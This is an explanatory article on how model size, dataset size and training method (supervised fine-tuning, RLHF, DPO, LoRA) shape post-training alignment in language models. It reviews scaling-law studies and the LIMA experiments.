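# How model size and dataset size affect post-training alignment in language models

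## What is being scaled, and what counts as effective alignment

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its parameters are the numerical weights that training adjusts, and it reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict each token in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. The resulting base model already has most of the knowledge and language ability of the finished system, but it can only continue the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may well produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training is all later training that shapes how the model behaves. It turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests.

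"Alignment" has a fairly modest meaning here. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) aimed to make models act as their users intend, which they broke down into being helpful, honest and harmless. They specified that their training captured the wishes of about 40 hired labellers and the researchers who instructed them, not any wider notion of human values.

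The question of whether alignment works better in bigger models or with more data contains many separate questions, because "bigger" can refer to several quantities that can vary independently, and "better" has at least five reasonable meanings.

### From base model to assistant

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People, or more often now another language model, write good answers to a set of prompts, and the base model trains to reproduce them. Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of a course on post-training that the objective is still next-token prediction, but the loss (the number that training reduces) normally counts only the tokens of the answer, so the model learns to write answers rather than prompts. Developers also adjust the weights in steps ten to a hundred times smaller than in pretraining, because the data are much narrower and the model could easily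 overfit them.

Judging an answer is often easier than writing a good one, and the next kind of data, preference pairs, makes use of this. Each pair consists of two answers to one prompt and a label marking the better one. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labellers to rank between four and nine answers per prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 pairs.

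A reward model trains on such pairs until it can give any answer a score. Developers typically start from the SFT model and swap its last layer, which predicts tokens, for one that outputs a single number. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training raises the probability that the formula assigns to the labellers' choices. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change the probabilities. A reward of 3 therefore means little by itself, and raw rewards from two separately trained reward models are not on a common scale, which makes it hard to compare "reward" across model sizes.

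Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to use. The model in training, called the policy, writes answers to a set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The objective, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, gives it, has two parts:

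maximise (average reward) − β × (KL divergence from the starting model)

KL divergence measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the initial model, and β sets how strongly training penalises that movement. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an approximation, and is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on. A policy that moves far enough can find bad answers that score well, and after that point a rising score no longer indicates rising quality, which is called overoptimisation.

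Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their argument starts from the objective above. For any given reward, the best possible policy has an exact form: take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it by e^(reward/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that expression for the reward gives β times the logarithm of (policy probability / starting probability), plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The extra term would be very expensive to compute. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that involves only the policy, the starting model and the preference pairs:

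loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] )

In this formula, π is the policy's probability for an answer, π_ref is the starting model's, y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in Bradley–Terry. Each update of direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the most weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. In theory, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, but DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, while an RLHF policy keeps writing new answers and getting scores for them, so the two methods may not reach the same policy at every model size.

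Some tasks don't require a model of human preferences because the answer can be checked directly, as with a sum or a program that has tests. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named training on such tasks "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in *Tülu 3*, an openly published post-training recipe. The model earns a reward only if a check confirms its answer. *Training Pipeline*, a set of teaching slides from Calvin University, extends the idea to tool use, where the check is whether the model called the right tool with the right arguments. Much of this trains skill more than conduct, but it is included here because some checkable tasks involve following instructions, such as using exactly two paragraphs, and because it is now part of the same pipeline as other post-training methods.

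Tülu 3 applied SFT, DPO and verifiable rewards in that order, but the order is a convention. According to Lambert, several leading recipes of 2026 train separate specialists for different kinds of task, then distil them into one model by training it on its own answers with all the specialists as teachers. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, describes another variant for the largest model, which trains five specialists with reinforcement learning, merges their weights and ends with SFT.

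### What "scale" can refer to

For a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token, parameter count is a fairly simple measure of size. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some layers with many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. It therefore has both a total parameter count and a much smaller active count. A Google model in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) has 26 billion parameters in total, almost seven times the 3.8 billion it activates per token. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the computation per token depends on the active count, while memory use and the capacity to store knowledge depend on the total. Experiments are needed to find out which count predicts how the model responds to post-training.

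Dense models have a smaller version of the same problem. The tables that convert tokens into numbers and back also contain parameters, which some researchers count and others leave out. The "3.7B" model in the K2-Horizon family has 3.8 billion parameters without these tables and 5.1 billion with them, which is 34% more. For the 32B model the increase is 8%. Because the choice of count affects small models more than large ones, it changes the slope of any curve drawn through the family. RLHF also involves a reward model with its own size, so "a larger model" in an RLHF study may mean a larger policy, a larger reward model or both. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, all against reward models of 6 billion.

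Data vary in kind more than parameters do. Pretraining datasets contain trillions of tokens. Post-training datasets are far smaller, and the unit used to measure them differs by stage.

| Recipe | SFT | Preference data | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | about 13,000 prompts | 33,000 prompts, each with 4 to 9 ranked answers | 31,000 prompts |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | about 1 million examples | about 1 million pairs | about 10,000 prompts |

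InstructGPT's 33,000 preference rankings contain roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, so counting rankings instead of pairs makes its preference data look about thirty times smaller than Tülu 3's. Those pairs are less informative than the same number of independent ones, because the same few answers recur within each ranking. In reinforcement learning, the number of prompts is an even poorer measure of how much training took place, because the policy can answer one prompt many times and each complete answer (a rollout) earns its own reward.

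The number of SFT examples can also hide growth in their length. Lambert's lecture puts the Tülu 3 SFT set at about 300 million tokens and the set for Olmo 3, an open reasoning model from about a year later, at about 20 billion. This growth came as models began to train on long written-out reasoning. SFT for the largest K2-Horizon model used 330 billion tokens. *A Survey of Post-Training Scaling in Large Language Models* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes alignment as traditionally a minor fraction of training computation. For the largest InstructGPT model, *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026), an overview for engineers, gives 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT and 60 for reinforcement learning, or 0.1% and 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain the underlying GPT-3 model. Patterns across model sizes that older studies found with so little post-training may not hold when post-training is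 a thousand times longer.

### Why parameters and pretraining tokens are hard to tell apart

Most researchers who study model size post-train and compare the models in a published family instead of training their own base models. But developers seldom vary only size within a family. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 2 trillion pretraining tokens for the 1B model, 4 trillion for the 4B, 12 trillion for the 12B and 14 trillion for the 27B. The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest and was trained on 7 times as many tokens. If it then responds better to alignment training, the cause could be its size or its larger pretraining dataset.

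When models of different sizes train on the same text, the smaller ones see more tokens per parameter. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a Romanian model family, describes five sizes that all trained on 131 billion tokens. The smallest, with 160 million parameters, saw 791 tokens per parameter, while the 6B model saw only 22. A study that varies size can hold either total tokens or tokens per parameter constant, but not both, so a claim about "the effect of size" depends on which one was held constant.

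Comparisons of model size are less reliable between families than within one. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of compressed small models, points out that parameter count across families is confounded with training data and tuning recipe, and that the released files do not show what data or computation went into each size. Two of the families in that study also switch from dense to mixture-of-experts at their largest size, so their largest models differ from the smaller ones in architecture as well as size.

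Some developers publish checkpoints, snapshots of a model saved during training, which partly solve this problem. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a family in which every size trains on about 2 million tokens per step, and compares the sizes at the same step, when all of them have trained on the same amount of data. The K2-Horizon release allows a similar comparison, since its 3.7B, 7B and 32B dense models share one pretraining recipe and 22 trillion tokens. Its finished assistants are harder to compare because the developers fitted the post-training to each model's ability. SFT used 250 billion tokens on the 3.7B and 7B models and 330 billion on the largest. Both small models also went through an extra stage to stop them from falling into repetitive loops, and the 0.9B model ended with distillation instead of SFT. A fair test of size would start from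 the base checkpoints and give them all the same post-training.

### Power laws and their exponents

Researchers often summarise the effect of scale as a power law, in which some measure of error falls as a fixed power of size or data:

error = A × D^−α

D is the quantity that grows, A is a constant, and α is the scaling exponent. Suppose a model gets 40% of test items wrong after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, and the exponent is 0.3. Ten times the data multiplies the error by 10^−0.3, which is almost exactly one half, so the error falls to 20% at 10,000 examples and 10% at 100,000. The first 9,000 extra examples remove 20 percentage points of error, while the next 90,000 remove only 10. With an exponent of 0.1, a tenfold increase would remove about a fifth of the error, and halving it would take roughly a thousand times the data.

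On a log-log plot, a power law is a straight line with slope −α. If two models have the same exponent, their lines are parallel, and the better model keeps the same proportional lead at any amount of data. If their exponents differ, the lines converge or cross, and which model does better depends on the amount of data. For this reason, the laws that researchers have fitted to fine-tuning combine model size and data in one formula.

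When larger models are also trained on more tokens, a comparison by parameter count alone can overstate the effect of size. Suppose error falls as N^−0.1 with parameters N and, separately, as T^−0.1 with pretraining tokens T. In the Gemma 3 family, tokens rise roughly as the 0.6 power of parameters. A fit of error against parameters alone would then give an exponent of 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.16, which is 60% too large.

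### Five measures of effectiveness

Take two invented models, which sit a test of some desired behaviour before and after the same post-training.

| Model | Before | After | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30 | 60 | 30 points | 43% (30 of 70) |
| Large | 70 | 85 | 15 points | 50% (15 of 30) |

The **final level** is the score after post-training, which is 85 for the large model and 60 for the small one. This may be the only number that matters to someone deciding which model to release, but it is a poor measure of the training's effect because the large model was already ahead before training.

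The **gain** is the change in score from before to after training, and here the small model's gain is twice the large model's. That does not seem enough to conclude that alignment training is half as effective on the large model, which could have matched a gain of 30 only with a perfect score. Comparing the share of errors removed corrects for this and puts the large model slightly ahead, but it assumes that zero errors is attainable. If ten of the hundred items had faulty answer keys and no model could get them right, the large model would have removed 15 of 20 avoidable errors (75%) and the small one 30 of 60 (50%). Gains can also mislead because a base model may score badly when it does not answer in the expected format, and part of its gain then comes only from learning the format.

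The **alignment tax** is the ability a model loses on other tasks because of alignment training. Ouyang and colleagues used the term for drops on public language tests after RLHF, which they reduced by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training. A tax figure covers only the tasks tested. It is also hard to interpret without the alignment gain, since a model that has barely changed will have lost very little ability.

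**Effort to target** is the data or compute needed to bring a model to a fixed standard. The small model needed its entire training run to reach a target of 60, while the large one started at 70 and needed no training. For a target of 85, the large model needed its entire run, and the small one never reached it, so the small model's effort is unknown. The comparison also depends on the unit, because training on a thousand examples takes about ten times as much compute in a model with ten times the active parameters. A large model can therefore need less data than a small one but more compute to align.

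All four depend on who or what does the scoring. Ouyang and colleagues mainly measured how often labellers preferred a model's answers to those of a fixed baseline model, a win rate that would change with a different baseline. Other studies count refusals of harmful requests or correct answers on a benchmark. Türkoğlu cautions that a model can match human preferences without being truthful or safe, so a trend across sizes on one of these measures may not appear on another.

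**Durability** is how well the result survives further training, such as a customer's fine-tuning on its own documents or a deliberate attempt to remove refusals. Suppose further training lowers each invented model's score by 10 points. The small model drops to 50 and keeps two-thirds of its gain. The large one drops to 75 and keeps only a third, but still behaves much better than the small one. A researcher can also measure how many examples it takes to push each model back to where it started. This is effort to target in reverse, and it has the same ambiguity between data and compute.

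## Supervised fine-tuning: how model size and number of examples combine

Researchers have fitted several scaling laws to supervised fine-tuning, and a few combine model size and amount of data in one formula. The laws predict test loss, which measures how poorly the fine-tuned model predicts the tokens of example answers outside its training data. A model with lower loss imitates such answers more closely, but it may not behave better.

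### Effective data transferred

The earliest of these laws expresses the benefit of pretraining as an amount of fine-tuning data. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) trained some models on Python code from scratch and others on English text first and then Python. For each pretrained model, they calculated how much extra Python a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss, and called this amount the effective data transferred. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, this was about 1,000 times the Python it had trained on.

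As long as data were scarce, one formula fitted the results across four orders of magnitude in model size and three in dataset size:

effective data transferred = 19,000 × D^0.18 × N^0.38

Here D is the amount of Python in characters and N is the parameter count without the embedding tables. The exponent on model size is about twice the one on data, so making the model 10 times larger had about the same effect as using 100 times as much Python. That ratio was specific to pretraining on English. When half of the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, the exponent on data dropped to 0.096, and making the model 10 times larger had about the same effect as using 9,000 times as much Python. Presumably the model had already learned much of what extra Python would have taught it. The formula breaks down when Python is plentiful, and the smallest pretrained models even did worse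 than models that had not been trained on English.

Hernandez and colleagues suggested inserting the formula into the standard loss law for models trained from scratch, which has one term for model size and one for data. If the data term is much larger, the model-size term is negligible, and the loss becomes a constant divided by the product of a power of N and a power of D.

### A law in which size and data multiply

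Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, fitted a formula of this kind directly, with a floor added:

loss = A / (X^α · D^β) + E

D is now the number of fine-tuning examples. X is one other factor, which can be model size, the number of pretraining tokens or the number of weights added for fine-tuning. E is the loss that would remain however large X and D became. A, α and β vary with the task and the method.

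The Google researchers pretrained their own models with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion parameters. They trained one set on about 280 billion tokens of English and German, and the other on about 206 billion tokens of English and Chinese. All models in a set were trained on the same text, so the effect of size isn't mixed with the effect of pretraining data. They fine-tuned the models on up to 4.5 million examples of English–German translation, 25 million of English–Chinese translation or 900,000 of news summarisation. They fitted the law to the smaller models and datasets, then tested it on the 16B model and the largest datasets.

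They compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, with methods that train fewer weights, such as LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes the original weight matrices and adds to each one the product of two thin matrices. Training changes only these thin matrices, and their inner dimension, called the rank, determines how many weights LoRA adds. At rank 4, the team's default, the added weights equaled 0.19% of the 1B model's weights.

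| Task | Method | Exponent on model size (α) | Exponent on data (β) | Data increase worth one doubling of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | Full | 0.52 | 0.15 | 11× |
| English–German | LoRA | 0.36 | 0.081 | 22× |
| English–Chinese | Full | 0.34 | 0.14 | 5.4× |
| English–Chinese | LoRA | 0.31 | 0.025 | about 5,400× |
| Summarisation | Full | 0.24 | 0.087 | 6.8× |
| Summarisation | LoRA | 0.11 | 0.03 | 13× |

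The last column follows from the form of the law. Subtracting E leaves the reducible loss, A / (X^α · D^β). Multiplying the data by c divides this by c^β, whatever the value of X. Ten times the data therefore removes the same fraction of the reducible loss at every model size. For English–German, this fraction is 1 − 10^−0.15, or 29%, with full fine-tuning and 17% with LoRA. The absolute drop is smaller in a larger model because it has less reducible loss. With the published constants, going from 100,000 to 1 million examples reduces this loss from about 0.45 to 0.32 in the 1B model and from about 0.15 to 0.11 in the 8B model. Comparing only the absolute drops, 0.13 and 0.04, could give the false impression that the 8B model learned a third as much from the same data.

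Doubling the model divides the reducible loss by 2^α. Getting the same reduction from data alone requires m times as many examples, where m^β = 2^α, so m = 2^(α/β). For full fine-tuning on English–German, m is 2^(0.52/0.15), or about 11, so the 2B model needs about an eleventh of the 1B model's examples to reach the same loss. Each example takes twice as much compute in the larger model, so the fine-tuning compute falls to about two elevenths, or 18%. Excluding pretraining, a larger model reaches a given loss with less compute whenever α is greater than β, as it is in every row of the table.

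The figure of 5,400 for LoRA on English–Chinese mostly indicates that extra data hardly helped over the range tested. It isn't reliable as a literal value because it comes from dividing by an exponent of only 0.025.

### Do size and data really multiply?

An alternative to the product law is an additive law, A/X^α + B/D^β + E, in which extra data removes the same number of points at every model size instead of the same fraction. Zhang and colleagues tried both and found similar errors on held-out predictions. When model size varied, the product law had an average error of 0.0048 against the additive law's 0.0079 on English–German, and 0.018 against 0.022 on English–Chinese. On summarisation the additive law was slightly better, at 0.013 against 0.014. Each fit used only four model sizes. The product law's predictions were also far off at 16B in some settings, including LoRA on English–Chinese.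 Zhang and colleagues attributed this to the small number of sizes and the unstable pretraining of that 16B model.

Newer results tend to favor a multiplicative law. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used data from customers of Baseten, a company that trains and runs models for other businesses. They trained Qwen3 models of 4B, 8B and 14B with LoRA on 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 examples of two tasks. Tripling the data cut the loss by about 20% on one task and 8% on the other, and the percentages were nearly the same at all three model sizes. Under an additive law, the percentage should rise with model size, because the loss falls by the same amount but starts lower in larger models. The test is fairly narrow, since the largest model was only 3.5 times the size of the smallest and the percentages refer to total loss, including the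 floor. The additive law is standard in pretraining, but *Skaling* (2026) reports that adding one exponent that couples size to data reduces extrapolation error by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

O'Neill and colleagues also fitted loss against model size alone, using six Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B and 5,000 examples per task. The exponents were 0.40 to 0.51 for full fine-tuning and 0.31 to 0.40 for LoRA. These values are not far from those for translation in the table, though the error margins are wide. They also used three mixture-of-experts models to test which parameter count best predicts the loss. The geometric mean of the active and total counts (the square root of their product) predicted it better than either count alone. For a model with 3.3 billion active parameters out of 30.5 billion, that mean is 10 billion, and the model's loss after fine-tuning matched that of a dense model with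 about 8.5 billion parameters.

### Larger models or more pretraining

Zhang and colleagues found that model size helped fine-tuning more than pretraining data did. The exponents for pretraining tokens ranged from 0.073 to 0.21 across the two methods, and each was lower than the matching exponent for model size. For full fine-tuning on English–German, doubling the model removes 30% of the reducible loss, and doubling the pretraining tokens removes 14%. The second figure comes from the 1B model alone and uses snapshots from partway through pretraining in place of models trained on less text. If anything, using snapshots should exaggerate the value of pretraining data, because a mid-run snapshot is usually worse than a model whose training was planned to end at that point.

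A study by Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, suggests one reason why more pretraining can stop paying off. Barnett, of the research group Epoch AI, fine-tuned 15 snapshots of a 2.8B model on five datasets and fitted this law:

loss = (A · p^−α + G) · f^−β + E

In this formula, p is the number of pretraining steps and f is the amount of fine-tuning data. G, the transfer gap, is the part of the bracket that pretraining cannot reduce. For a made-up encyclopedia about a fictional world, G was 2.57, while the pretraining term had fallen to about 0.05 by the last snapshot, so unlimited further pretraining on the same kind of text would have removed 2% of the reducible loss. For recent mathematics papers, which resemble the pretraining text more closely, it would have removed about 20%. The exponent on fine-tuning data ranged from 0.059 to 0.228 across the five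 datasets, so an exchange rate measured on one task does not reliably predict the rate on another.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning as data grow

In the table, full fine-tuning has the higher data exponent on every task, which suggests that it makes better use of large datasets. Some of the difference may come from the fitting. The LoRA runs used 8,000 to 100,000 examples, while the full fine-tuning runs started at 100,000, or at a million for English–Chinese. The fitted loss floors also differ. On summarisation, E is 0.98 for full fine-tuning and 0.2 for LoRA, although the task is the same. With a lower floor, more of the loss is treated as reducible, so the same improvement is a smaller fraction of the reducible loss and gives a smaller exponent.

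Giving LoRA more weights to train lowered the loss very little in these experiments. Zhang and colleagues raised the rank from 4 to 128 on the 1B model and found exponents of 0.0044 at most, so a 32-fold increase in added weights removed no more than 1.5% of the reducible loss. *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of ways to teach models new facts, found a similar plateau as rank increased to 64. In contrast, the gains from using larger base models showed no visible plateau up to 14B.

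Rank matters more when the dataset is too large for the added weights to absorb. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models at ranks from 1 to 512 on the Tülu 3 instruction data and on a set of reasoning examples. At high ranks, LoRA learned as fast as full fine-tuning. At low ranks, it kept pace at first and then learned less efficiently, and the lower the rank, the sooner it fell behind.

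The article's figures also allow a rough estimate of the limit. Earlier research found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and memorising a typical training set takes at most about 1 bit per token. On an 8B Llama model, each unit of LoRA rank adds about 3 million parameters. Memorising the roughly 300 million tokens of the Tülu 3 set would therefore take 150 million parameters, or about rank 50. For the 20 billion tokens of Olmo 3's set, the same calculation gives 10 billion parameters, more than the model has. Both figures are upper limits, because a model can learn to answer well without memorising its examples. Still, they give reason to doubt that LoRA's good results on small datasets extend to the largest recent ones.

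Two sets of experiments from Baseten fit this account. Baseten (2025) found that, on a task of writing up clinical conversations, LoRA at ranks 1 and 4 fell behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, while LoRA at rank 8 and above kept up. O'Neill and colleagues used only 5,000 examples and rank 64. Full fine-tuning had the same or lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. The gap in loss narrowed with model size, from 0.008 nats at 0.6B to 0.003 at 32B (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). When an automated judge scored the outputs of two 8B models, each trained both ways, LoRA did at least as well as full fine-tuning.

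Poor settings may explain part of LoRA's apparent disadvantage elsewhere. Most implementations multiply the added matrices by a scaling factor. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026), which tested 1B and 8B Llama models, suggests that the conventional factor is too small and that raising it can lower the loss further than tuning the learning rate alone. O'Neill and colleagues got slightly worse results when they raised the factor, but they had already fixed a high learning rate, so the two findings may be compatible.

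LoRA needs far less capacity for reinforcement learning than for supervised fine-tuning. With the usual algorithms, one reward for a complete answer provides about one bit of information, however long the answer is. Schulman and colleagues trained on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 answers to each, which provides about 320,000 bits. Rank-1 LoRA adds about ten times that many parameters to an 8B model, and it did as well as full fine-tuning, as this estimate would suggest.

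### The slow start and the rectified law

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, found that fine-tuning loss follows a power law only once the dataset is large enough. In a power law, every tenfold increase in data cuts the reducible loss by the same proportion. They fine-tuned 30 models of 100 million to 7 billion parameters on translation, summarisation and FLAN, a collection of tasks phrased as instructions, using datasets of 200 to 1.6 million examples. As the number of examples grew, the loss fell slowly at first, then more steeply, and only later settled into the straight line that a power law makes on a log-log plot.

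Their "rectified" law accounts for the slow phase with a new term in the denominator:

loss = B / (D_l + D^β) + E

D_l, the "pre-learned data size", represents what the model has already learned about the task from pretraining. The concept builds on effective data transferred. New examples barely change the sum while D^β is small compared with D_l. Once D^β is much larger, D_l has little effect and the formula reduces to the ordinary power law.

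Suppose β is 0.5 and D_l is 100. Going from 100 to 1,000 examples raises the denominator from 110 to about 132 and lowers the reducible loss by 16%. Going from 1 million to 10 million raises the denominator from 1,100 to about 3,260 and lowers the reducible loss by 66%. The two parts of the denominator are equal at 10,000 examples, so D_l is not a count of examples, despite its name.

Across all models and datasets, the rectified law had an average fitting error of 0.007, compared with 0.036 for the older form with the same number of constants. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) has since applied the rectified law to machine-written training text. Stronger models left the slow phase after fewer examples. Of the three datasets, the instruction data took the longest to reach the power law, which makes it harder to forecast alignment training from a small pilot run.

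Lin and colleagues fitted each model separately, so their law has no term for model size. But if D_l differs between two models, the same extra examples will generally remove different fractions of their reducible loss during the slow phase, so the product law, which predicts equal fractions, can hold only for larger datasets. Zhang and colleagues used at least 8,000 examples, and Hernandez and colleagues used datasets too large to show the slow phase.

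Parameter count was also a poor guide to which of the 30 models would perform best after fine-tuning. Its correlation with final performance was −0.21 on the instruction data, 0.36 on translation and −0.24 on summarisation. In one comparison of four models, the one that ended up best had only 124 million parameters but had already been through instruction tuning. The 30 models differed in architecture and pretraining data as well as size, so these correlations don't contradict the size effects that other researchers found within a single model family. But they do mean that a rule such as "doubling the model is worth 11 times the data" doesn't help in choosing between families.

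### From loss to alignment

Using these laws to predict alignment assumes that lower loss means better output. Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, found cases where it did not. They pretrained a 3B model on web text in different languages, fine-tuned snapshots of it on translation, and measured the loss and the quality of the translations. When the pretraining text included both languages, more pretraining improved both measures. When the pretraining text was all English and the English–French fine-tuning set was fairly small, more pretraining kept lowering the loss, but translation scores stopped rising and sometimes fell.

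Similar caution applies to the results of Zhang and colleagues. In most of their experiments, lower loss correlated strongly with better output, with coefficients stronger than −0.8. But the correlation was only −0.18 when they varied model size under full fine-tuning on English–German. This setting has the highest model-size exponent in the table, so the largest benefit of size they measured in loss may have brought little improvement in translation quality.

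Loss seems to be a more reliable guide to output quality when the runs being compared share a model, a dataset and a training method. Among such runs, O'Neill and colleagues found that lower loss generally went with higher scores from the automated judge for each customer's task. The link was weak across model families. Before any fine-tuning, Llama models had lower loss but worse scores than Qwen models of similar size on some tasks. The link also failed when the team repeated the same 5,000 examples. After about two passes, test loss began to rise, while judged quality held steady or improved through eight passes. The judge was not fully independent, because the training examples had been revised until they satisfied it.

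The other assumption is that laws fitted to translation and summarisation also hold for alignment data. Both tasks constrain the answer fairly tightly, whereas a user's question may have many good replies, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether their law extends to open-ended writing. Work on instruction data has so far answered this only in part. Schulman and colleagues found that loss on the Tülu 3 set fell linearly with the logarithm of training steps. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) fits a power law to each domain of an SFT mixture, counting the domain's own examples plus whatever transfers from the others. Model size enters that law only as part of a constant. The fitted curves drop quickly and then flatten, which is compatible with the claim that 1,000 examples can be enough.

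*Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025) evaluates chat replies from models of several sizes after training on 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000 instruction examples. It uses AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model compares a chatbot's replies with those of a reference model. Scores rose steadily with the number of examples, even for a 1.5B model. However, the study used a method that selects the most informative examples, so the trend might be weaker for an ordinary sample.

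No law yet seems to combine model size and example count for chat behaviour as the product law does for translation loss. At most, the direction of the trade-off probably carries over, so within one family a larger model should need fewer demonstrations to imitate them equally well. The figure of 5 to 11 times the data for each doubling of model size, under full fine-tuning, is specific to the tasks on which Zhang and colleagues measured it.

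## How many demonstrations are needed, and when more stop helping

According to scaling laws for supervised fine-tuning, every extra example lowers the loss a little. But a well-known result is that 1,000 examples can turn a base model into a good assistant. Both can be true because a small further drop in loss may change nothing a user would notice. The number of demonstrations needed therefore depends on what they are meant to teach. About a hundred can be enough to teach a model how to format an answer, while ten thousand have made little difference to some behaviors.

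### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, proposed an explanation of why so few examples might suffice, which they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It has two premises and a conclusion:

- A model acquires almost all of its knowledge and ability during pretraining.
- Alignment training teaches it which of the formats and styles it already knows to use with people.
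- A fairly small set of examples is therefore enough.

The conclusion follows only if a style is also easy to pick out. A base model has seen many forum answers and how-to articles, so it can already write like a helpful expert, and a few examples may be enough to get it to do so. But being a good assistant might also involve hundreds of separate choices about when to refuse, ask a question or admit ignorance. If each choice needed its own examples, the conclusion could be false even if both premises were true. A small data requirement wouldn't prove the premises either, since a model might learn a new skill from few examples.

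The hypothesis also implies that small and large models should need a similar number of examples, because both are learning the same style. This assumes that the small model can write in that style at all. The larger model should still be the better assistant after the same fine-tuning, because it usually learns more in pretraining.

### What LIMA tested

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LIMA, a 65B LLaMA model, on 1,000 pairs of prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens in total. They took 750 of the pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for creative writing, and wrote or edited the other 250 themselves. The prompts were varied, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers compared LIMA with other models on 300 new prompts, and rated its answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's DaVinci003,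 which had been trained with RLHF.

The most relevant comparison for the amount of data was between LIMA, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, and Alpaca 65B, the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 machine-written examples. Crowd workers tended to prefer LIMA. Since the datasets also differed in quality and variety, this shows that 1,000 good examples can beat 52,000 weaker ones, but not whether adding more good examples would have helped.

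To separate these factors, the team ran further experiments on a 7B model and had ChatGPT rate the helpfulness of its answers from 1 to 6. Increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold did not improve the rating. Filtering 2,000 Stack Exchange answers for quality raised it by half a point. Training on 2,000 varied Stack Exchange questions also worked better than training on 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions, although the two sources differ in other ways too.

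The well-known figure of 1,000 examples comes from a 65B model, but the evidence that more examples don't help comes from a 7B model. Only a footnote hints at whether the number depends on model size. In it, Zhou and colleagues report that 1,000 examples could tune the 7B model, but that training was more stable with at least 2,000. The plateau may also be specific to the set-up. The extra examples all came from one source, so they may have added little variety, and a language model's helpfulness ratings on a six-point scale could easily miss gains in accuracy.

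Held-out loss would have been a poor guide to when to stop training. As LIMA trained, its loss on held-out Stack Exchange answers rose, which is normally a sign of overfitting, but ChatGPT's ratings of its outputs also rose. The same happened with 7B and 30B models. The team chose checkpoints by hand, using a development set of 50 prompts separate from the 300 test prompts.

Very small additions to the data sometimes had large effects. LIMA's original training set contained only single-turn conversations, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. After the team added 30 multi-turn dialogues and retrained from the base model, the model failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Six training examples with unusual formatting requirements also seemed to help the model follow other such requirements, including for a marketing plan,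 a type of document missing from its training data.

LIMA was weaker at refusing harmful requests. Its training set included 13 examples of declining such requests in part or in full. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit. Ten prompts are too few to estimate a rate precisely, but the failures show that the dataset was not enough for reliable refusals, even though it was enough for a pleasant and useful style.

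### Style levels off early, but ability may not

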